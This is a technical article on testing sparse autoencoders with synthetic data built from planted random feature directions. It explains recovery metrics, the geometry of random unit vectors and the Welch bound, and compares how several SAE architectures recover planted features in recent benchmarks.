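# Random and uneven feature directions in synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders

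## Planted dictionaries and how recovery is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Nobody has the correct list of parts for a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on synthetic data. They choose a set of directions, mix them into artificial activations, train an SAE on the mixtures and measure how many of the directions it recovers. In nearly all such tests the directions are random.

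### Activations, features and superposition

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The list has several hundred entries in small models and several thousand in large ones, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A single entry can respond to several unrelated concepts, so the simplest way to interpret the vector, treating each entry as one concept, can fail badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (one entry of the vector) in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

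Interpretability researchers look for concepts in directions that combine several neurons, as well as in single neurons. A feature direction is a vector in activation space that represents one concept. The further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script that has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and no single neuron tracked the script nearly as well.

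A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions. A model that stores more than $D$ features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Overlap causes interference. If features A and B have a cosine of 0.2 and B is active with strength 5, a reading along A comes out at 1 even when A is absent. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a model can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. The interference is then mostly small and rare, and a nonlinear readout can suppress it.

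### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $f$ of mostly zero values, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} f_j w_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $L$ entries of $f$ is a latent. The vector $w_j$, a column of the decoder matrix, is that latent's direction, and the set of all $L$ directions is the learned dictionary. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear; the plainest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

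$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty $S$ on lists that are not sparse.

Without some pressure towards sparsity, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the data in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. The L1 method applies this pressure with the penalty $S(f) = \sum_j |f_j|$, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents. The penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. For example, if a latent should output 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the output itself, the best output is 1.5. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this shrinkage by refitting the sizes of the active coefficients without the penalty.

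A TopK SAE doesn't use the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of its output and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter fixes the number of active latents in advance. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The average number of active latents per input is called L0. Some latents stop firing during training, so many SAEs add an auxiliary loss term to train these dead latents.

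### Why plant the answer

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality for SAEs trained on real models, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on several indirect signs, including reconstruction error and their own judgement of whether the latents made sense. They also called toy models with known answers "crucial to our early progress".

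Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model describe each latent and tested how well the description predicted where the latent fires. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, and reconstruction scores were similar too. The gap was wider in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues allow that a random network may pass on sparse structure already present in the text, in which case the latents are not pure artefacts. Even so, a good score on these measures cannot establish that the SAE has found something the model learned.

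A planted test removes the doubt about the answer. The experimenter fixes $N$ directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$, the planted dictionary, and generates each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b,$$

where $c_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$ on that input, zero for most features, and $b$ is a constant bias that many experimenters set to zero. The SAE sees only $x$. Afterwards the experimenter can compare the learned directions with the $d_i$ and the firing of the latents with the $c_i$. The formula has the same form as the SAE's decoder, so the test gives the SAE every advantage: the data really are sparse sums of fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 planted features, accordingly describe it as a lower-bound test. An architecture that fails here has little hope on a real model.

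Passing a synthetic test is weaker evidence than failing one. Shi and colleagues point out that success holds for the generator that produced the data, and that applying the result to a real network requires checking that the network's features behave like the planted ones. The planted features could differ from real ones in how often they fire, which ones fire together, how large their coefficients are, and how their directions are arranged.

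### The toy data of 2022

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe drawing the planted directions at random as a convention of dictionary learning, the branch of signal processing that SAEs come from. The practice entered work on language models in 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on whether an SAE could take features out of superposition.

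They drew 512 directions uniformly from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions. On average about five features were active at a time, each with a coefficient between 0 and 1. To make the data more like what a network might produce, they made some features much more frequent than others and made certain features tend to fire together. Then they trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. It recovered the planted directions almost completely for L1 coefficients from roughly 0.03 to 0.3 and for learned dictionaries between one and eight times the size of the planted one, although they had thought it might plausibly reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. They concluded that "no fancy sparse coding methods are needed", at least on toy data. Other researchers soon reproduced the toy result, and Bricken and colleagues cite the report as a forerunner of their own method.

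Activations from a 31-million-parameter language model gave different results. Dictionaries of different sizes agreed poorly with one another, and even the largest had no dead latents, although oversized dictionaries on the toy data had many. The report lists several possible causes, including dictionaries that were too small, incomplete training, noise, and too little superposition in the toy data. Another is geometry, because directions drawn from a whole sphere have negative entries, whereas the language model's activations are mostly positive. Sharkey later attributed the poor language-model results mainly to undertraining. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge compared toy data with a far smaller language model in follow-up slides titled *Minor sparse coding update* and found a much closer resemblance. Undertraining may explain the earlier mismatch, but that does not settle whether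 real feature directions look random.

In the comments beneath the 2022 report, a reader objected that all the planted features had the same scale, which nothing guarantees in a real network. One of the authors agreed that there was no principled reason for it. The reader also asked why they had not let a small network learn its own superposed directions. The author answered that such networks push their features about as far apart on a sphere as they can, and that random points in 256 dimensions come close to the same arrangement. This is still the best short argument for random dictionaries, but it depends on large language models trained on text also spreading their features as widely as they can.

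### Scoring the reconstruction

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbb{E}\,x \rVert^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation, because the denominator measures spread around the mean. Worse reconstructions score below zero, and Choi and colleagues recorded −0.38 for one ReLU SAE on data in which a few features fired far more often than the rest. Explained variance is the only score here that can be used unchanged on real models, because it doesn't require a planted dictionary. But it depends only on $\hat{x}$, and an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using directions that match nothing in the planted dictionary.

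### Scoring the directions

For their toy data Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used what they called mean max cosine similarity, here the mean best cosine. For each planted direction, find the learned direction closest to it, and average the cosines:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, \cos(w_j, d_i)$$

The order of the latents doesn't affect the score, and the learned dictionary need not be the same size as the planted one. The weakness is that one latent can be the best match for several planted directions. The authors noted that the measure also fails to detect redundant copies of a feature.

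The matched cosine score closes the first gap by allowing each direction only one partner. With all directions scaled to length 1, it is

$$\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\; \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of planted with learned directions. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all. Song and colleagues took the measure from independent component analysis, a related technique for separating mixed signals. They also apply it to two SAEs trained separately on the same data, which makes it usable on real models as a test of consistency. The absolute value means that a learned direction pointing exactly the wrong way still counts as a match.

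The denominator matters when the two dictionaries differ in size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs of 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features, so the score is a sum of 4,096 terms divided by 4,096. An SAE that perfectly recovered a quarter of the features and none of the others would score 1.

Uniqueness is the share of latents that have a planted feature to themselves. For each latent $j$, let $i^*(j)$ be the planted direction with the largest absolute cosine to $w_j$. Then

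$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\big|\{\, i^*(j) : j = 1,\dots,L \,\}\big|}{L}.$$

If ten latents are all nearest to the same feature, they add one to the numerator of uniqueness and ten to the denominator. Uniqueness does not depend on how close each latent is to its nearest feature.

These scores can differ widely even in two dimensions. If two directions are planted at 0° and 40°, and an SAE learns directions at 18° and 108°, it has found neither planted direction. The latent at 18° is the best match for both, with cosines of 0.95 and 0.93, so the mean best cosine is 0.94. One-to-one matching pairs the planted direction at 40° with the other latent, where the cosine is only 0.37, and the matched cosine score drops to 0.66. Uniqueness is a perfect 1, since each latent is nearest to a different planted direction. The problem arises because the planted directions are close together, which rarely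 happens in a random dictionary in hundreds of dimensions.

Some researchers instead report the percentage of planted directions whose cosine similarity with at least one learned direction reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, without requiring one-to-one matches. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing these percentages with matched cosines from another paper as if both measured the same recovery rate.

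### Scoring the firing

A latent can point the right way and still fire at the wrong times. To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector of its nearest planted feature $i^*(j)$. The detector answers yes whenever $f_j > 0$, and the right answer is yes whenever the feature is active on that input. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature really was active. Recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fired. The F1 score combines them:

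$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64, which is closer to the lower of the two values. The benchmark reports the average score over all latents. Because any value above zero counts as firing, a latent that activates weakly on interference from overlapping features loses precision even when its strong activations are all correct.

### Two meanings of MCC

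The abbreviation MCC means different things in different papers. SynthSAEBench and Song and colleagues use it for the mean correlation coefficient, which, despite its name, is the matched cosine score and compares directions. Choi and colleagues use it for mean coefficient correlation. They pair the latents with the planted features by direction, then compute for each pair the correlation between the latent's values and the true coefficients across many inputs. They call the matched cosine score DCS, for decoder cosine similarity.

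The direction and coefficient scores can differ substantially on the same SAE. In a test with 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, Choi and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE that scored 0.98 on directions and 0.83 on coefficients. They then froze the decoder and replaced the encoder with direct optimisation of the sparse coefficients for each input. This raised the coefficient score to 0.98 and left the direction score unchanged. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the encoder, and a reader who mistook 0.83 for a matched cosine would wrongly blame the dictionary.

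### Four departures from random directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build correlation, hierarchy and very unequal firing rates into their data, but state that they do not model complex feature geometry beyond the overlap that superposition brings. Real activations may depart from a random dictionary in four ways, each of which changes what a planted test can show. A mean offset is a large component that all activations share, which corresponds to a large $b$ in the generative model. Unequal norms mean that some features contribute much longer vectors than others. Doubling $d_i$ has the same effect as doubling every $c_i$, so an experimenter can plant unequal norms through either term. Uneven angular spread means that the directions crowd into some parts of the space and leave others nearly empty. Clustering means that the directions form groups with small angles between members, as in the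 example of the two planted directions 40° apart.

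## The angles between random unit vectors

Making a random dictionary takes two steps. For each planted direction, the experimenter draws $D$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its length:

$$d_i = \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}, \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_D)$$

The normal distribution makes every direction equally likely because its density depends only on the length of $g_i$. Coordinates drawn evenly between −1 and 1 would fill a cube, whose corners are further from the centre than its faces, so the directions would crowd towards the corners. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw the 16,384 directions of SynthSAEBench from a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, then adjust them slightly. Because this method fixes the whole distribution of angles, an experimenter can work out how crowded a random dictionary is before generating any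 data.

### A single pair

Since every direction is equally likely, we can rotate the space until one of the two vectors lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of a unit vector's $D$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages $1/D$. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{D}$. In 768 dimensions it is 0.036, which corresponds to an angle of about 88°.

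The full distribution is also known. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the cosine $\rho$ as

$$g(\rho) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(D/2)}{\Gamma((D-1)/2)}\,(1-\rho^2)^{(D-3)/2}, \qquad |\rho| < 1.$$

So $\rho^2$ follows a Beta$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{D-1}{2}\right)$ distribution, with mean $1/D$. Cai and colleagues also prove that the angles, measured from 90° and suitably rescaled, approach a normal distribution as the number of vectors and the number of dimensions both grow. In 768 dimensions the normal approximation is good, and about 95% of pairs have a cosine between −0.071 and 0.071.

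### The nearest neighbour

A typical pair of directions in a random dictionary is therefore close to perpendicular. But an SAE is most likely to confuse a feature with the feature whose direction is closest, and each of the 16,384 directions has 16,383 others that could be close to it. The nearest-neighbour cosine measures this closeness as the largest absolute cosine between a direction and any other, averaged over all directions in the dictionary.

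Its expected value follows from the law for one pair. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that two random directions have an absolute cosine of at most $t$. Once one direction is fixed, its cosines with the other $N-1$ are independent, so all of them stay below $t$ with probability $F(t)^{N-1}$. The expected nearest-neighbour cosine is

$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - F(t)^{N-1}\right) dt.$$

For $N = 16{,}384$ and $D = 768$, the integral is 0.148, which corresponds to an angle of about 81°. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report about 0.15 for their benchmark.

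An appendix to their paper also gives a shortcut, $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, which comes to 0.112 here, too low by a quarter because it omits a factor of 2 inside the square root. The chance that a random cosine exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-Dt^2/2}$. With $N$ random cosines, the largest lies near the point where $N e^{-Dt^2/2} = 1$, which is $t = \sqrt{2 \ln N / D}$. This usual leading term gives 0.159, about 7% too high, because the rough exponential overstates how often large cosines occur.

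The table compares both formulas with the exact law for five dictionary sizes. All its values are calculations from the formulas above.

| Features | Dimensions | Typical cosine | Nearest neighbour, exact law | $\sqrt{\ln N/D}$ | $\sqrt{2\ln N/D}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.148 | 0.112 | 0.159 |
| 1,048,576 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.179 | 0.134 | 0.190 |
| 262,144 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
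| 1 billion | 2,304 | 0.021 | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.134 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.363 | 0.284 | 0.402 |

Crowding depends weakly on the number of features. In the first two rows, having 64 times as many features in the same space raises the nearest-neighbour cosine by only a fifth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated dictionaries of many sizes and also found that crowding changed little between 16,000 features and a million. The number of dimensions has a much stronger effect.

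Random directions are therefore not always nearly perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, each of 3,200 random directions has a neighbour at a cosine of about 0.36, an angle of 69°. If that neighbour is active with strength 5, the reading along the first feature is about 1.8 even when the first feature is absent. Feature directions can thus overlap far more in a small synthetic test than in a large model with the same ratio of features to dimensions.

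The random law can also be used to check whether a set of directions is random. Cai and colleagues propose a test that rejects an even spread over the sphere when the smallest angle in a sample is too small. In their five-dimensional simulations, the test rejected over 99% of samples when the correlation between coordinates was 0.9, but only 18% when it was 0.5. They also note that the test does not check for gaps, which are regions of the sphere that contain no points. A dictionary can therefore be quite uneven even when its smallest angle is typical of random directions.

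### Standing in for a billion features

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but a benchmark with 16,384 is small beside any plausible guess. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that 16,384 features in 768 dimensions imitate a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google language model with 2,304-dimensional activations. Their argument relies on the nearest-neighbour cosine depending only weakly on the number of features $N$. The cosine grows with the square root of $\ln N$ and shrinks with the square root of $D$, so nearest neighbours in a small dictionary in a small space can be as close as those in a huge dictionary in a larger space.

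The exact distribution supports the comparison and suggests that it is conservative. A billion random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.129, a little below the benchmark's 0.148. Matching 0.148 in that space would take several hundred billion directions.

The argument assumes that Gemma's features point in random directions. If they form groups, their nearest neighbours will be much closer than the formula predicts, however many dimensions the model has. The argument also measures difficulty by the nearest neighbour, although every active feature causes interference. With $k$ equally strong active features, the combined interference on a reading is typically $\sqrt{k/D}$ times the strength of one of them. The benchmark has about 34 active features on an average input, which gives 0.21. The same 34 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would give 0.12, and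 Gemma would need about 100 active features to match the benchmark's interference. Matching the angles also doesn't reproduce the shortage of latents. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, which is a quarter of the benchmark's features but only about 0.0004% of a billion.

### Mutual coherence and the Welch bound

Signal processing has an older and stricter measure of crowding. The mutual coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions:

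$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

Mutual coherence depends only on the closest pair of features, whereas the nearest-neighbour cosine is averaged over all features. A random dictionary of the benchmark's size contains 134 million pairs, and the distribution of the cosine for one pair implies that the closest should have a cosine of about 0.21. Sigg, Dikk and Buhmann (2012), in *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence*, warn that mutual coherence can mislead when most of the cosines are small, and they also examine the whole distribution.

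With more directions than dimensions, $\mu$ cannot reach zero. The lowest value it could take follows from a limit on the sum of all the squared cosines. Consider the $D \times D$ matrix $S = \sum_i d_i d_i^\top$. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the dictionary lies along each of $D$ perpendicular axes, and they add up to $N$ because every direction has length 1. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared cosines, including each direction's cosine of 1 with itself. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when all the terms are equal, so

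$$\sum_{i,j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{N^2}{D}.$$

Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, credit this bound to Welch. It holds with equality exactly when the dictionary is a unit norm tight frame, meaning that it covers every direction of the space equally. Subtracting the $N$ self-cosines and averaging over the remaining pairs gives the Welch bound on mutual coherence, since the largest value cannot be below the average:

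$$\mu \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-D}{D(N-1)}}$$

For the benchmark's dimensions, the bound is 0.0352. The typical cosine in a random dictionary is 0.0361, so random directions are almost as far apart as possible on average. The most closely aligned pair has a cosine of about 0.21, six times the bound.

Part of that gap may be impossible to close. *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* shows that a dictionary reaches the Welch bound only if every pair of directions has the same absolute cosine, which with real numbers requires $N \leq D(D+1)/2$. Even within that limit, such a dictionary may not exist. For five directions in three dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is always at least 0.447, although the bound is 0.408. A carefully built dictionary, where one exists, can still have a much smaller maximum absolute cosine than a random one. The paper describes 50 directions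 in 25 dimensions whose pairwise cosines are all 1/7 in absolute value, whereas the closest pair in a random dictionary of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.6.

The reply to the 2022 toy-data report claims that random points nearly match the arrangement a small network would learn. This is therefore true of the average overlap, but it applies less to the closest pairs, which could overlap much less than they would by chance if the network learned to space its features apart.

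### Pushing the directions apart

SynthSAEBench includes an optional step to reduce overlaps that arise by chance. Starting from the random draw, gradient descent lowers

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

plus a penalty that keeps each direction close to length 1. Afterwards the program rescales every direction to length exactly 1. The standard benchmark uses 100 steps of this.

The step reduces the sum of squared cosines, which the Welch argument bounds from below. For $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, the step can remove at most a fraction $(D-1)/(N-1)$ of a random dictionary's average sum. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, that is 4.7%, which would lower the typical cosine from 0.0361 to 0.0352. The sum could fall by about half with twice as many features as dimensions, and to zero with no more features than dimensions, because the directions could then all be perpendicular. The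 software's documentation, Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, notes that its orthogonal setting becomes approximate once features outnumber dimensions.

Getting stuck is not the main problem when minimizing the sum of squared cosines, because Mixon and colleagues prove that every local minimum is a global one. *Auto-tuning unit norm frames* (2010) shows that descent on this sum is also descent on the squared distance from a perfectly even dictionary. A large random dictionary is already nearly even, so it doesn't have far to move.

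Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the step lowered the nearest-neighbour cosine by roughly 10 to 20% across a range of sizes, with larger reductions for small dictionaries. The bound allows this because it applies to the total, so close pairs can move apart while many distant pairs move slightly closer. For the benchmark, the reported value of about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from the 0.148 expected without the adjustment, so switching the step on and off at that size would be a weak test of whether near-perpendicular directions matter.

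### Why random directions are the default

The superposition picture already assumes directions much like these. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from the linear representation hypothesis, which they describe as the idea that a model represents concepts as nearly orthogonal directions. Directions drawn from a normal distribution in several hundred dimensions are nearly orthogonal without further adjustment, and they add no structure that could help or hinder an SAE.

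Mathematical theory also supports using random directions. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Murdock and Lucey (2020) explain in *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential* that the field's central results need a dictionary whose directions are not too similar. When two directions nearly coincide, several different sparse combinations can produce almost the same data, and a small change in the input can produce a very different code. Low mutual coherence, meaning that no two directions are very similar, guarantees that a sufficiently sparse code is unique. Experimenters who plant random directions thus choose a case in which recovery ought to be possible.

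These are good reasons to start with random directions, but they are not evidence that natural data produces them. Sigg and colleagues point out that a learned dictionary can describe data more sparsely by placing more directions where the data is dense, which raises the coherence. They trained dictionaries of 1,000 directions on 160-sample stretches of recorded speech. Without a limit on coherence, the dictionaries covered some parts of the space far more heavily than others, and they needed an explicit penalty to come close to even coverage. The same pressure could act on any system that represents unevenly distributed data, though speech recordings differ from language-model activations.

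The remaining reason for using random directions is a lack of knowledge about what to choose instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that they do not know how to set the number of features or the level of superposition, and a more elaborate arrangement of directions would need many more such guesses. In the published configuration of their software, the only setting that changes the angles is the orthogonalisation step, which spreads the directions more evenly than chance would. They therefore state as a limitation that the benchmark models no complex feature geometry "aside from superposition noise".

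## What sparse autoencoders recover from random dictionaries

In tests from 2026 that all used random feature directions, SAE recovery ranged from almost complete to almost none. Uneven geometry cannot explain the failures, so they are the baseline for judging how much it affects recovery.

### The benchmark with 16,384 features

SynthSAEBench uses 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the data's other properties resemble those of a language model. The most common features fire on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features belong to small trees. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, as "dog" implies "animal", and siblings never fire together. The firing of features across the whole dictionary also has weak random correlations. The activations have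 an average length of 28, the same as in layer 10 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

They trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million activations. JumpReLU latents output zero below a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs learn to reconstruct each activation separately from their first 128, first 512, first 2,048 and all 4,096 latents, which pushes general concepts into the early latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs select their active latents one at a time.

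Matryoshka SAEs scored best on F1 and matched cosine, although their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but did badly on both recovery scores. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost identically. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, recall improved and precision fell.

No SAE exceeded an F1 of about 0.88. To see how much of the shortfall was unavoidable, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. A probe is a linear classifier trained on the correct labels, which an SAE is not given. The probes' average F1 was 0.974, so a linear classifier can detect these features accurately despite the overlap between directions. The comparison is slightly inexact because the SAE's average covers the features nearest to its latents, which may not be the 4,096 most frequent.

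The benchmark does not show how much of the remaining gap comes from crowded directions. With four times as many features as latents, an SAE can often lower its squared error by using one latent to represent a mixture of features, which is called hedging. Features that fire together encourage the same mixing. Strengthening the random correlations raised explained variance for most SAEs and lowered F1 slightly.

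### Crowded angles and Matching Pursuit

Another experiment varied how crowded the features were without changing how they fired. It placed the same 16,384 features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions and trained every SAE at an L0 of 25. The exact law for random directions gives a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.25 in the smallest space and 0.11 in the largest. Over the same range, the combined interference from 34 equally strong features falls from 0.36 to 0.15 of one feature's strength.

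Explained variance fell with crowding for every architecture except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better in crowded spaces, but their matched cosine and F1 scores got worse.

The reason lies in how they encode. Matching Pursuit starts with the whole activation as its residual, $r_0 = x$. At each step it picks the latent with the largest projection on the residual and subtracts that latent's contribution:

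$$j_t = \arg\max_j\; w_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{j_t}$$

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents from $x$ at once. If two active latents overlap, both respond to the part they share, and the decoder may add that part twice. Matching Pursuit subtracts each latent's contribution and then measures what remains, so it can use any latent that points roughly in the right direction.

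In a small space, some latent nearly always points partly along the residual. With 4,096 random latents and a residual in a random direction, the best-aligned latent in 256 dimensions has an expected cosine of about 0.22 with the residual, and subtracting its contribution removes about 5% of the residual's squared length. In 1,536 dimensions the cosine is about 0.09 and the step removes less than 1%. An SAE that takes 25 such steps can therefore remove much more error in 256 dimensions without having learned any planted direction, so the training loss pushes its latents less strongly towards the right ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this as overfitting to superposition noise, and suggest it may be why SAEs with simple linear encoders have been so hard to beat.

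### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Other architectures besides Matching Pursuit can also reconstruct activations from the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input. The features fired independently, with no hierarchy among them. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and their average sparsity.

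When all features in the synthetic data fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the planted directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of 3,200 had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned direction. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the planted directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves training less room to settle on another solution. Chance matches would not reach the 0.8 cut-off, since the best of 3,200 random latents would have a cosine of only about 0.35 with a given feature.

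The same 0.35 helps explain the good reconstructions. One well-chosen random latent can account for about 12% of an activation's squared length, and the SAE may use 20.

In the other version, the firing rates varied from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three each recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues state the 0.8 cut-off only for the BatchTopK count above, but presumably used it here too.

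Firing rates in this design are skewed, so the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK found the most frequent features, it missed only rare ones that contribute little to the data. The other three missed features responsible for almost half of all firings, yet explained variance did not distinguish them from TopK.

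Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a similar mismatch in a much smaller test, with 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, about eight active features, and plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the 200 training runs met the success criterion, which required every planted feature to have its own latent at a cosine of at least 0.95. The median planted feature's best cosine averaged between 0.47 and 0.73 across the ten settings, against about 0.35 for random latents.

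The design included pairs of features in which one fired only with the other, but recovery also failed without them. Doubling the training time or switching to the small random batches that practitioners normally use changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 runs with those batches produced no full recovery.

Nearly perfect reconstruction is unsurprising here. The SAEs had 75 or more active latents in a 64-dimensional space, 12 to 28 times as many as the planted features called for. With so many, an SAE can rebuild an activation without finding its sparse structure. The penalties may have been too weak to prevent this. All five that Plascencia tried were at or below 0.01, whereas Sharkey and colleagues recovered their toy features with coefficients between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, though the two losses may be scaled differently. However, a stronger penalty did not always help within the range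 Plascencia tested, because alignment peaked at 0.003 and fell at 0.01.

### More features in the same space

Choi and colleagues raised the number of random directions in the planted dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288, keeping 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per input. Every SAE had as many latents as there were planted features. The table gives matched cosine scores when all features fire equally often. Its last row is their own method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL).

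| Method | 3,072 features | 6,144 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| BatchTopK | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Matryoshka | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.18 is close to chance. The best of 12,288 random latents has an expected cosine of 0.15 with a planted direction, and one-to-one matching can only lower the average. At the largest size, the TopK SAE learned effectively nothing about the planted dictionary, though it still explained 40% of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained 57%, more than any other SAE at that size, but its recovery score was also close to chance.

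Closer angles cannot explain much of the collapse, because quadrupling the number of random directions raises the nearest-neighbour cosine only from 0.134 to 0.146. The number of active features stayed the same, but each feature appeared less often in the training data. Choi and colleagues trained for five passes over one million activations at every dictionary size, and a given feature appears in about 19,500 of those activations in the smallest dictionary and about 4,900 in the largest. ConSDL recovered the directions from the same million, so the data held enough information. The test does not show whether ordinary SAEs would have matched ConSDL with more data. SynthSAEBench, by comparison, uses 200 million activations.

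The tests also used uneven firing rates, with a feature's frequency falling as a power of its rank. With 3,072 features, this lowered TopK's score from 0.98 to 0.75 at the steepest setting. With 12,288 features, it raised TopK's score from 0.18 to 0.36, probably because the most common features now appeared often enough to learn. ConSDL scored 0.92 or above throughout. It did worst when frequencies fell most steeply, where it used roughly twice as many active latents as there were active features in the data.

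The ranking of the architectures changes from test to test. Matryoshka SAEs led on SynthSAEBench but did worst in the table's easiest column, probably because nested dictionaries suit SynthSAEBench, which has a hierarchy and too few latents. Choi and colleagues planted independent features and supplied enough latents for all of them. BatchTopK matched TopK at 3,072 features here but failed on a dictionary of nearly the same size in the test by Korznikov and colleagues.

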